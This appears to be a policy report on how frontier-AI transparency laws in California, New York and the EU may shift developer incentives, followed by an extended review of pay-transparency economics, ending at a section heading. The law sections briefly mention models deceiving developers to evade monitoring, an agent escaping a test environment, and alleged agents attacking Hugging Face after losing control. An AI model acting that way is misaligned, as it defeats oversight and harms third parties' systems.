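# Unintended Equilibrium Effects of Transparency Mandates on AI Developer Behavior

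## What AI transparency laws require, and what an equilibrium effect is

A transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose specified information to the public, a regulator or another named audience. Governments have long imposed such duties on banks, food makers and listed companies, and have recently extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require these companies to disclose how they plan to keep their models safe, what their tests found and any serious safety incidents.

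Supporters usually defend such laws by pointing to the benefits for people who read the disclosures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law of September 2025, opens with legislative findings, which are reproduced in full in an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to the findings, more information about what frontier models can do would increase public trust, and prompt incident reports would let the government respond to new dangers. The major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but unevenly, so the legislature concluded that the state had to make reporting mandatory and uniform. The findings also endorse the principles of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Brookings' *What is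 California’s AI safety law* describes a longer-term hope that disclosure will build up information for later AI policy.

Most of this reasoning assumes that people will make better decisions with the disclosed information, while the developer goes on testing, planning and building as before. One finding mentions aligning incentives and another lists competition as an expected benefit of transparency, but neither explains how this would happen. The following pages examine how developers will respond to having to disclose. A company that expects its rivals, its customers and the attorney general to read its safety plan may well write a different plan. The effects of disclosure can be hard to guess. Revealing coworkers' pay lowered average wages, while revealing pay across employers raised them.

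### A two-firm example

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar AI models to the same customers and share a yearly profit of 100. Each model is either sound or flawed. Basic safety work produces a sound model half the time. Careful work, which costs a firm 6, produces one nine times in ten. Only the firm itself knows how careful it was and how its model did in testing, which economists call private information. Customers cannot tell the two models apart, so they split evenly between the firms, each firm earns 50, and neither has a reason to pay for careful work.

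Now a law requires both firms to publish the result of a standard test. A sound model always passes, and a flawed one passes half the time by luck. A pass is therefore a signal of soundness, meaning an observation that is more likely if the model is sound than if it is flawed. Suppose a customer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Out of four such models, on average two are sound and pass, one is flawed and passes, and one is flawed and fails. The customer's updated belief, meaning the revised chance that the model is sound, should therefore be two in three after a pass and zero after a fail. If only one firm passes, all the customers go to it. Otherwise they split as before.

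If the firms keep doing basic work, the law raises the share of customers using a sound model from 50 to 62.5 percent, because customers leave a model that fails whenever the other one has passed. This gain of 12.5 percentage points is the direct effect, which comes from recipients acting on the disclosed information while everyone else behaves as before.

But the firms will change their behavior in response to the law. A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the others are doing. If Birch does basic work, careful work raises Alder's chance of passing from 75 to 95 percent and its expected profit from 50 to 60, or 54 after the cost of that work. If Birch does careful work, Alder earns 44 by doing careful work and 40 by doing basic work. Careful work is therefore Alder's best response either way, and the same is true for Birch. Both firms end up doing careful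 work, and customers are right to trust a pass. This is an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In this equilibrium, 94.5 percent of customers use a sound model, and each firm earns 6 less than it did before the law.

The equilibrium effect is the outcome once everyone, including those who must disclose, has adjusted to the disclosure and to each other. Here it is more than three times the direct effect, and it benefits customers. But a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers because rivals learn from what it discloses, can change this result. Suppose the published report on careful work also teaches the other firm some useful engineering, which costs the discloser 5. If Birch does basic work, Alder now earns 49 from careful work and 50 from basic work. If Birch does careful work, Alder earns 39 from careful work and 40 from basic work. Both firms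 therefore go back to basic work, and only the direct effect remains.

These figures are invented and don't indicate the size of anything in the AI industry, but the structure of the problem carries over. Customers read the same test results in both versions, and the outcome depended on a second reader whom lawmakers did not have in mind. The terms of the actual laws therefore matter a good deal, especially who has to disclose what, when and to whom.

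### California: SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

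The central duty is to publish a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for testing its models and acting on the results. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would see a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its handling of risks from internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it). The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful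 human oversight, or evading control. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the report they already publish on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, if it contains this information. The act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so developers don't have to publish a report for a model that stays inside the company.

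Disclosures about internal deployment are confidential. Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it may set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. Incident reports go to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The act exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents.

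The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's servers could fall outside the duty to report if it hurts nobody and does not deceive its developer.

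A case like this arose in 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators the details of all the incidents it knew of. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which are far older than SB 53. If the allegations are true, the state learned the number of incidents by investigating and is still trying to get the remaining details.

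The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but no penalty in it for breaching them. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It is also liable if it fails to comply with its own published framework, which gives the framework legal force, although the developer still decides what to put in it.

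Two other provisions affect what outsiders learn. Developers may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The act also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the attorney general or federal authorities. A developer deciding what to leave out of a document therefore has to consider that its own safety staff might report it.

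California has since moved beyond disclosure. SB 53 was part of a turn by state legislators from liability towards transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. About a week later, after alarm over incidents with rogue AI, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even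 stronger* (2026) set out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of December 2026 it doesn't bind anyone, but developers already have good reason to prepare for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. These dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

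The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds, ten subjects for the framework, report at release and grounds for redaction. It differs mainly in giving the regulator more power over developers. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks. A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries on internal use needs the regulator's agreement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

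New York's regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. Each of them must file a disclosure statement naming its significant owners and renew it every two years, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. It may also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, including requirements for what happens after an incident. New York's duties are less settled than California's because the office can expand them without going back to the legislature.

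Other states are following. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, counts Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' measures.

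### The European Union: the AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more companies, and most of the information it requires goes to a regulator. Every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must draw up technical documentation that includes the model's test results. The provider must give this to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they fall into the class with heavier ones.

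That class consists of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

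These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine on August 2, 2026, and models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €300 million, compared with $1 million in California. A developer deciding what to disclose, and how frankly, should care far more about an error in its EU disclosures than in its California ones.

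The Act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. Developers can sign the Code as a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, is five days even if no one is hurt, so the Code covers some events that SB 53 does not. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive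 material.

So a developer that operates in both places writes much the same documents twice, and the fuller European version goes to officials who must keep it confidential.

### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that requires these disclosures or one that overrides state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the federal reports.

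The pressure on the states has come mostly from the White House. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Such an order does not itself strike down a state law. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

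Congress came closer to preemption in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In July, Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and Trahan joined him. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

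*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation cap how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only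 after 18 months.

Meanwhile, the administration is acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize current White House practice, and report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If any of this becomes law, whoever reads developers' disclosures will be able to stop a release. That changes developers' best response again, because reporting a test result candidly could then prevent a launch.

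### Who receives what

The table sorts the duties in California, New York and the EU by content and audience. The New York entries apply from January 2027, and the EU entries cover models with systemic risk.

| Content | Public | Regulator | Rivals | Customers and investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | California, New York: the framework, with redactions. EU Code: a summary where necessary | California, New York: the public version. EU Code: the full framework | Everything public | Everything public |
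| Test result | California, New York: summaries at release. EU Code: a summary where necessary | California, New York: the public version. EU: documentation on request, and a model report under the Code | Everything public | Everything public. EU: companies building on the model also get technical information |
| Incident | Anonymized, aggregated annual reports from the regulator (California from 2027, New York from 2028) | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours. EU: without undue delay, 2 to 15 days under the Code | The annual reports | The annual reports |
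| Internal use | Only the part of the safety plan that deals with it (California, New York) | California, New York: summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same part of the plan | The same part of the plan |

None of the laws names rivals as an audience, but rivals can read whatever the public can, so the two columns match in every row. If a developer posts a test summary on its website for citizens and journalists, competing laboratories can read it too, and their staff are probably its most expert and motivated readers. Redaction helps only in part, because it hides the passage from everyone, and rivals can learn from the note explaining it that the passage contained a trade secret worth protecting. Confidential filing keeps the information from rivals unless it leaks, but it also keeps it from customers, investors and outside researchers, so only the regulator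 can react to it.

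## Pay disclosure inside a firm: why average wages fell

Economists have good data on how employers respond to pay disclosure because governments have required it in many places and at different times. Between 2004 and 2016, 13 American states passed laws protecting workers who tell each other what they earn. The direct effect supporters expected was that underpaid workers would learn that their colleagues earned more, ask for a raise and get it. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) examines how employers respond and finds that average wages fell by about 2 percent.

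These laws create within-firm pay transparency, the disclosure of what coworkers in similar jobs earn. In *Is Pay Transparency Good?*, Cullen (2023) calls this horizontal transparency and argues that it makes each raise more expensive for the employer. The next section covers laws that put pay ranges in job advertisements, which give workers different information. The section after that covers whether AI developers treat published safety plans as employers treat visible raises.

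### How the bargaining works

*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson 2021, revised August 2022), the working paper behind the article, models one firm and a large pool of equally productive workers. Each worker has an outside option, meaning whatever she would get if this firm did not hire her, and only she knows its value. Only the firm knows how much a worker's labor is worth to it. Both sides know how outside options and firm values are distributed.

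The firm first commits to a secret maximum wage for the job, the same for everyone. Each worker then names the wage she wants. If she asks for more than the maximum, she loses the job for good and takes her outside option. If she asks for less, the firm hires her and, in the simplest version of the model, pays what she asked.

Once hired, each worker has some chance of seeing what her coworkers earn. This chance is the level of transparency. Somebody at the firm will have asked for the most it is willing to pay, or very close to it, so a worker who sees the whole range of pay learns that maximum. If she gets to renegotiate, she asks for that amount and the firm agrees, since it still profits from employing her.

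The effects described so far only help workers, but transparency also leads the firm to lower the maximum wage it will pay, which Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson call the demand effect. The firm sets this maximum knowing that pay information might spread. If it agrees to pay one worker a high wage, her coworkers will find out and ask for the same, whereas under secrecy it would pay the high wage only to her. In the working paper's example, an employer refuses a raise by saying "I'll have to give everyone else a raise too". Transparency lets the worker know this is true, when she might otherwise suspect a bluff.

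Workers change their behavior as well. A high opening demand is worth the risk that the firm will reject it if the worker will be stuck with her opening wage. If she expects to see her coworkers' pay soon and catch up with the best paid of them, she can ask for little at first to secure the job and renegotiate later. This supply effect also pushes wages down, at least for workers who never get to renegotiate.

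### Why transparency acts like a loss of bargaining power

The full model also includes a bargaining weight, k, between 0 and 1. With probability k, a newly hired worker gets the firm's maximum wage instead of the wage she asked for. A higher k means more bargaining power for the firm, because the firm sets a lower maximum when that maximum is more likely to decide the wage. At k = 1, the worker's demand no longer affects her pay, and the firm is in effect making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

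Transparency has the same effect by another route. Let τ be the chance that a worker sees her coworkers' pay, and ρ the chance that she then renegotiates. The overall chance that a hired worker ends up with the firm's maximum is

Ω = k + (1 − k)τρ

How both sides bargain depends only on Ω. In equilibrium, a worker asks for her outside option plus an amount proportional to 1 − Ω, and the most the firm will pay is her value to it minus an amount proportional to Ω. Each amount is also multiplied by a term that depends on how the other side bargains. The firm will pay up to the full value of the labor when Ω = 0, and workers ask for only their outside options when Ω = 1. A law that raises τ therefore changes the outcome as a rise in k would, reducing workers' bargaining power even though it gives them more information.

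Under this formula, workers with the most individual bargaining power should lose the most. Suppose everyone who sees coworkers' pay renegotiates, and a law raises τ from 0 to 0.5. For workers who had all the bargaining power at the start (k = 0), Ω rises from 0 to 0.5. For workers who mostly took what they were offered (k = 0.8), it rises only from 0.8 to 0.9. Workers whose union bargains for them, or whose employer posts a fixed wage, have little individual bargaining power to lose.

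### The two extremes, worked out

Suppose workers' outside options, θ, and firms' values, v, are both spread evenly between 0 and 1.

When pay is fully secret, one worker's raise can't spread to others, so a firm facing take-it-or-leave-it demands accepts any wage up to v. A worker who demands w gets the job if v is at least w, which has probability 1 − w. Her expected gain over her outside option θ is therefore (w − θ)(1 − w). This is largest when w is halfway between θ and 1, so she asks for (1 + θ)/2. A worker with no outside option asks for 0.5, and one with an outside option of 0.6 asks for 0.8.

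Her chance of getting the job is 1 − (1 + θ)/2, or (1 − θ)/2. This averages 1/4 over all values of θ, so a quarter of workers are employed. Weighting each demand by its chance of success gives (1 + θ)/2 × (1 − θ)/2 = (1 − θ²)/4, which averages 1/6. Dividing by the share of workers employed, 1/4, gives an average wage of 2/3 for those hired.

Under full transparency, every hired worker learns the maximum and gets it, so the firm in effect posts a single wage, m. Workers accept if their outside option is below m, so the firm hires a share m of them and earns v − m on each. Its profit, (v − m)m, is largest at m = v/2, so it hires a share v/2 of the workers, which again averages 1/4 across firms. The wage times the share hired is v²/4, which averages 1/12 across firms. Dividing that by 1/4 gives an average wage of 1/3.

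In the halfway case of the same model, Ω = 1/2, the firm's maximum is 2v/3 + 1/12 and workers initially ask for 2θ/3 + 1/4, so the firm hires a worker whenever v exceeds θ by at least 1/4. Profit and workers' gains in the table are averages per worker in the pool, hired or not.

| | Full secrecy (Ω = 0) | Halfway (Ω = 1/2) | Full transparency (Ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage of those hired | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
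| Share of workers hired | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| Firm's profit | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Workers' gain over outside options | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.042 |

Going from full secrecy to full transparency halves the average wage and doubles profit. Employment is the same at both extremes and highest in between, because whichever side has all the bargaining power asks for too much. Workers under full secrecy lose some jobs worth having by demanding more than the firm will pay, while a firm under full transparency offers too little to attract workers with good alternatives.

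A firm with v = 0.8 shows how the demand effect works. Under full transparency, it posts a wage of 0.4 and hires 40 of every 100 workers, for a profit of 16. If it raised the wage to 0.5, it would attract ten more workers and earn 3 from them, but the raise for the first 40 would cost it 4.

Pay at the same firm also becomes more equal under transparency. Under secrecy, the firm pays 0.5 to a worker with no outside option and 0.7 to one whose outside option is just under 0.4. Under transparency, it pays both 0.4. The gap closes because both wages fall, with the better-paid worker losing 0.3 and the other losing 0.1. In this example, no worker the firm would hire under both arrangements earns more under transparency.

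These results depend on assumptions about how firms differ, so theory alone doesn't settle whether workers lose. *Do Workers Benefit from Wage Transparency Rules?* (2021) uses a separate model, in which firms adjust pay to manipulate what workers learn from it. There, transparency rules raise workers' payoffs when the distribution of productivity has a decreasing hazard rate, which roughly means a long tail of exceptionally productive firms. The rules may lower workers' payoffs when the hazard rate is increasing, as in the even spread used above.

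### Thirteen state laws

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson studied what they call "right of workers to talk" laws, state laws that forbid employers to punish workers for discussing their own pay or asking about a coworker's. Federal law had given some protection since 1935, but without punitive damages, and the state laws added fines or damages. The laws also seem to have changed what workers believed they could do. Between national surveys in 2010 and 2017–18, the share of private-sector employees who said their employer prohibited pay talk fell from 33.2 to 9.9 percent in states that passed such a law in that period, and from 24.2 to 18.6 percent in the other states.

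The wage data cover 2000 to 2016 and come from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. The researchers stopped in 2016 because similar federal protections for contractors' employees took effect that year. They looked at full-time private-sector workers aged 25 to 54 in states that passed a law during the period. They left out states that never did because they thought the adopting states were more like each other than like the rest.

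The researchers used an event study, which lines up the states by the year each law took effect. It compares wages in states that have a law with wages in states that will pass one later, adjusting for age, education, industry, occupation and other characteristics. If wages in the two groups move together before the laws and diverge afterwards, the laws are a plausible cause. The researchers detected no difference between the groups' wage trends in the six years before the laws.

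Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson estimate that wages had fallen behind by 2.2 percent one year after a law took effect and by 2.7 percent by the third year, with an average gap of 1.8 percent over the whole period since enactment. The published article summarizes the fall as approximately 2 percent. Its online appendix, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), *Supplement to "Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency"*, also reports an estimate that includes all the laws from 2004 to 2016, whereas the baseline follows a fixed group of earlier adopters. In this broader estimate, the fall is 1.7 percent in the first year and the same 2.7 percent in the third.

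These falls are relative to wages in states without a law. American wages rose by about 2.8 percent a year over the period, so an employer could produce a gap of this size without cutting anyone's pay, by withholding most of one year's raise. The fall is far smaller than the halving in the worked example. The laws moved firms only part of the way from secrecy to openness, and many American workers never bargained over their pay.

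Average wages can also fall when the mix of workers changes. Private-sector employment rose by about half a percentage point after the laws, and if the newcomers were badly paid, they would have pulled the average down. But even if employment rose by the upper end of the researchers' estimate and all the newcomers earned nothing, they would explain less than a third of the fall.

### Which workers lost most

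If bargaining power explains the fall, workers who negotiate for themselves should have lost the most. Earlier survey research found that Americans with a four-year college degree were 1.5 times as likely to bargain over pay as those without one, and that non-union workers were 2.3 times as likely as union members. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson therefore used education and union status as stand-ins for individual bargaining power.

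Wages fell by an average of 3.2 percent for workers with a four-year degree and by 2.5 percent in occupations with below-average union coverage. For workers without a degree and those in more unionized occupations, the falls were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published supplement, which divides the groups more finely, reports falls of 0.9 percent for workers with no college education, 1.3 percent for those with some college and 3.1 percent for those with a four-year degree. It also reports that after three years wages had fallen by 3.6 percent in the least unionized quarter of occupations and 1.8 percent in the most unionized quarter. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, the study's summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, gives a higher figure of 4 percent for college-educated workers.

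The pattern matches the model's prediction but is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the three education groups are not statistically significant. College graduates also differ from other workers in many ways besides how they bargain, as the authors acknowledge.

A comparison with government employees has a similar weakness. Many of their salaries were already public before these laws, so the laws should have affected them less. Their wages fell by an estimated 1.1 percent, with a margin of error running from a fall of 3 percent to a rise of 0.9 percent. That range includes both zero and a fall as large as the one in the private sector.

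### How far the evidence identifies a cause

The main assumption is that the timing of the laws was unrelated to where wages were already heading. The flat trends before the laws support this, but another policy or economic shock could still have hit the same states at about the same time. When each state is compared only with others in its region, the average fall is 1.7 percent, close to the main estimate, but the third-year fall of 2.4 percent is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.138).

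Standard methods can also make results from as few as thirteen states look more certain than they are. The researchers therefore assigned the laws' dates to states at random a thousand times to see how often chance alone would produce a fall as large as the real one. The main result remained significant at the 5 percent level, but the regional comparison did not.

The survey also doesn't record which workers share an employer, so it can't show whether pay inside firms became more equal or whether workers renegotiated after learning what a coworker earned, which are the steps that lower wages in the model. No one has directly measured how much more workers talked about pay, either. The event study is therefore fairly good evidence that wages fell after the laws, but weaker evidence that bargaining was the reason.

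### Nine studies in five countries

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson also found nine studies that estimated the effect of real pay transparency policies on all employees. Some of these policies reveal individual salaries, and others only the average gap between men's and women's pay. This difference doesn't matter in the model because, under certain conditions, a worker can work out the firm's highest wage from its average wage or its gender gap. Real employees may be unable to do this from an annual statistic, so the studies of individual salaries are probably the closer test of the model.

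The table arranges the supplement's figures by the share of workers whom a union or collective agreement covers.

| Labor market | What the policy reveals | Union coverage | Effect on average wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian universities, non-union | Individual pay | 0% | −2.4% |
| California cities | Individual pay | 17% | −1.4% |
| US universities | Individual pay | 25% | −0.9% |
| United Kingdom, first study | Gender gap | 30% | −0.8% |
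| United Kingdom, second study | Gender gap | 30% | −1.7% |
| Denmark | Gender gap | 67% | −1.0% |
| Austria, first study | Gender gap | 99% | 0.0% |
| Austria, second study | Gender gap | 99% | +0.2% |
| Canadian universities, union | Individual pay | 100% | −0.1% |

Wages fell more where fewer workers had collective agreements. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson found that wages fell by a further 0.18 points for every 10 percentage points less union coverage. At that rate, wages would fall 1.8 points more in a labor market with no unions than in a fully unionized one, which is most of the fall they measured in the United States. In six of the nine studies, men's wages fell more than women's, which fits the model if men tend to have better outside options.

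The comparison between the two Canadian rows is the most persuasive because both come from a single paper on the same kind of disclosure in the same sector. The rest of the pattern depends on few independent cases, since two studies look at the same British law and two at the same Austrian one. The British evidence has also weakened, as a 2023 paper that incorporates both British studies puts the fall at only 0.2 percent, according to its authors' note to Microeconomic Insights. The country comparisons therefore offer modest support for the bargaining explanation.

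### Experiments with hired workers

*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2017), an early draft of the research, describes an experiment in which 347 managers and 1,047 workers, all hired online, negotiated wages for a real task. Some managers negotiated with all their workers in one chat room, where everyone could see what the others were getting. Others negotiated with each worker in a separate room. Managers were randomly assigned to these arrangements, so differences in the results can't come from differences between the firms or states that choose transparency.

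Workers almost always ended up with equal pay in the common room but rarely did in separate rooms. Employers' profits were 50 percent higher in the common room. A later version of the paper, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), reports a 27 percent increase. Employers gained in both versions, but the size of the gain depended on how the researchers analyzed the experiment. A short online task also leaves out promotions, loyalty and the chance of a better offer next year, all of which affect ordinary pay negotiations.

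The 2017 draft also used records from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for household jobs and errands. On some jobs several workers were in the same place and could talk, while on others they worked apart. Final pay varied about a third less on jobs where they could talk. When employers adjusted pay during a job, they nearly always closed the whole gap between coworkers, and they were no more likely to make an adjustment when the gap was large than when it was small.

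This helps separate the bargaining explanation from a rival one, in which employers raise low wages because resentful workers slack off. An employer worried about morale would presumably act on the largest gaps first and might close them only partly, whereas a worker who has just learned what the employer will pay asks for all of it. Some workers in the experiment did show resentment by putting in less effort after learning that others earned more, but most of them kept working.

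### California's city managers

Pay can also fall after disclosure for a reason that has little to do with coworkers. In 2010 California required cities to submit their employees' salaries for posting on a public website. About two-thirds of the cities had already disclosed pay by choice, and Mas (2017) used them as a comparison group in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* In the cities that had kept pay private, top managers' compensation fell by about 7 percent relative to that of managers in the comparison group. Their quit rate rose by 75 percent, which would turn 8 departures per 100 managers each year into 14.

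Most of these were cuts in the dollar amount of pay, which employers usually avoid. The cuts were larger in cities that had paid more to begin with, but not in cities where pay was out of line with measurable features of the city. Larger cuts would be expected in those cities if the website had helped residents catch overpaid managers. Mas concludes that public dislike of high salaries explains the cuts better than accountability does.

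So the readers who mattered here were residents and voters, and councils may have cut some reasonable salaries. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson include the study among their nine, but the 1.4 percent in their table mostly reflects ordinary city staff, and its margin of error includes zero. The managers' cuts show that a mandate can lower pay substantially, but they are poor evidence for the demand and supply effects.

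Mas said in Princeton University's *Wage disclosures for public officials lead to salary cuts, high turnover rates* (2014) that researchers still had to find out whether transparency changes the relative bargaining ability of workers and employers. He also suggested that women managers had escaped the cuts either because men might have used secrecy more than women to inflate their pay, or because councils might have feared discrimination lawsuits if they cut women's pay. Employers may therefore consider legal risk, as well as the reactions of coworkers and voters, when they decide how to respond to disclosure.

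### Why firms keep pay secret anyway

Most firms try to limit what workers know about each other's pay, even though they should want transparency without a law if it raises profits. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson explain this as a commitment problem, in which a firm would gain by binding itself to a policy but can't make its promise believable.

The firm with v = 0.8 has an incentive to promise transparency and then break the promise. Under full secrecy it hires 60 of every 100 workers at an average wage of 0.65, and its profit is 9. Under full transparency it hires 40 at 0.4, and its profit is 16. So it would like to promise job applicants that it will post everyone's pay on a company message board. Suppose they believe it and initially ask only for their outside options, expecting to catch up later. The firm now has 40 workers who have asked for an average of 0.2. If it posts the wages, it has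 to raise all of them to 0.4 and its profit is 16, but if it doesn't, it keeps paying them what they asked for and its profit is 24.

Applicants know that every firm faces this temptation, so they ignore the promise and open with high pay demands, and the firm ends up with secrecy and a profit of 9. In the model, any firm that can choose its level of transparency without workers seeing it picks the lowest level the law allows. A mandate raises that minimum, which commits the firm to a policy it wanted but couldn't credibly adopt. Retailers achieve something similar when they promise to refund earlier customers if a price later falls, because the refunds make discounts expensive and help keep prices high.

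In this account, firms choose secrecy because applicants can't see how open a firm will be until they have agreed on a wage. The 2017 draft assumed that applicants could see this beforehand, and concluded that every firm would become transparent. If a firm visibly chooses secrecy, workers draw conclusions about what their labor is worth to it. Among the secretive firms, the one with the lowest value for labor earns nothing, because no worker ever asks it for less than that value. It does better by posting a wage. The firm with the next-lowest value then switches for the same reason, and so on until no secretive firms are left. TaskRabbit's records fit the draft's version. Employers there could advertise a fixed price that every applicant saw before bidding, and the share of jobs with a posted price rose by about 1 percent for each month the platform had been in a city.

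A few companies have found ways to make the promise believable. Buffer, a software company, put its salary formula in an app on its website, where employees can work out what their colleagues earn. The app also shows competitors what Buffer pays, and it is harder for the company to make an exception for a valuable recruit. According to the working paper, most firms need the commitment to come from legislation, preferably legislation that employers can't easily get around. A firm can neglect a message board or post false figures on it, but it has much less control over what coworkers tell each other.

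## Pay and price disclosure across firms: why the effect can reverse

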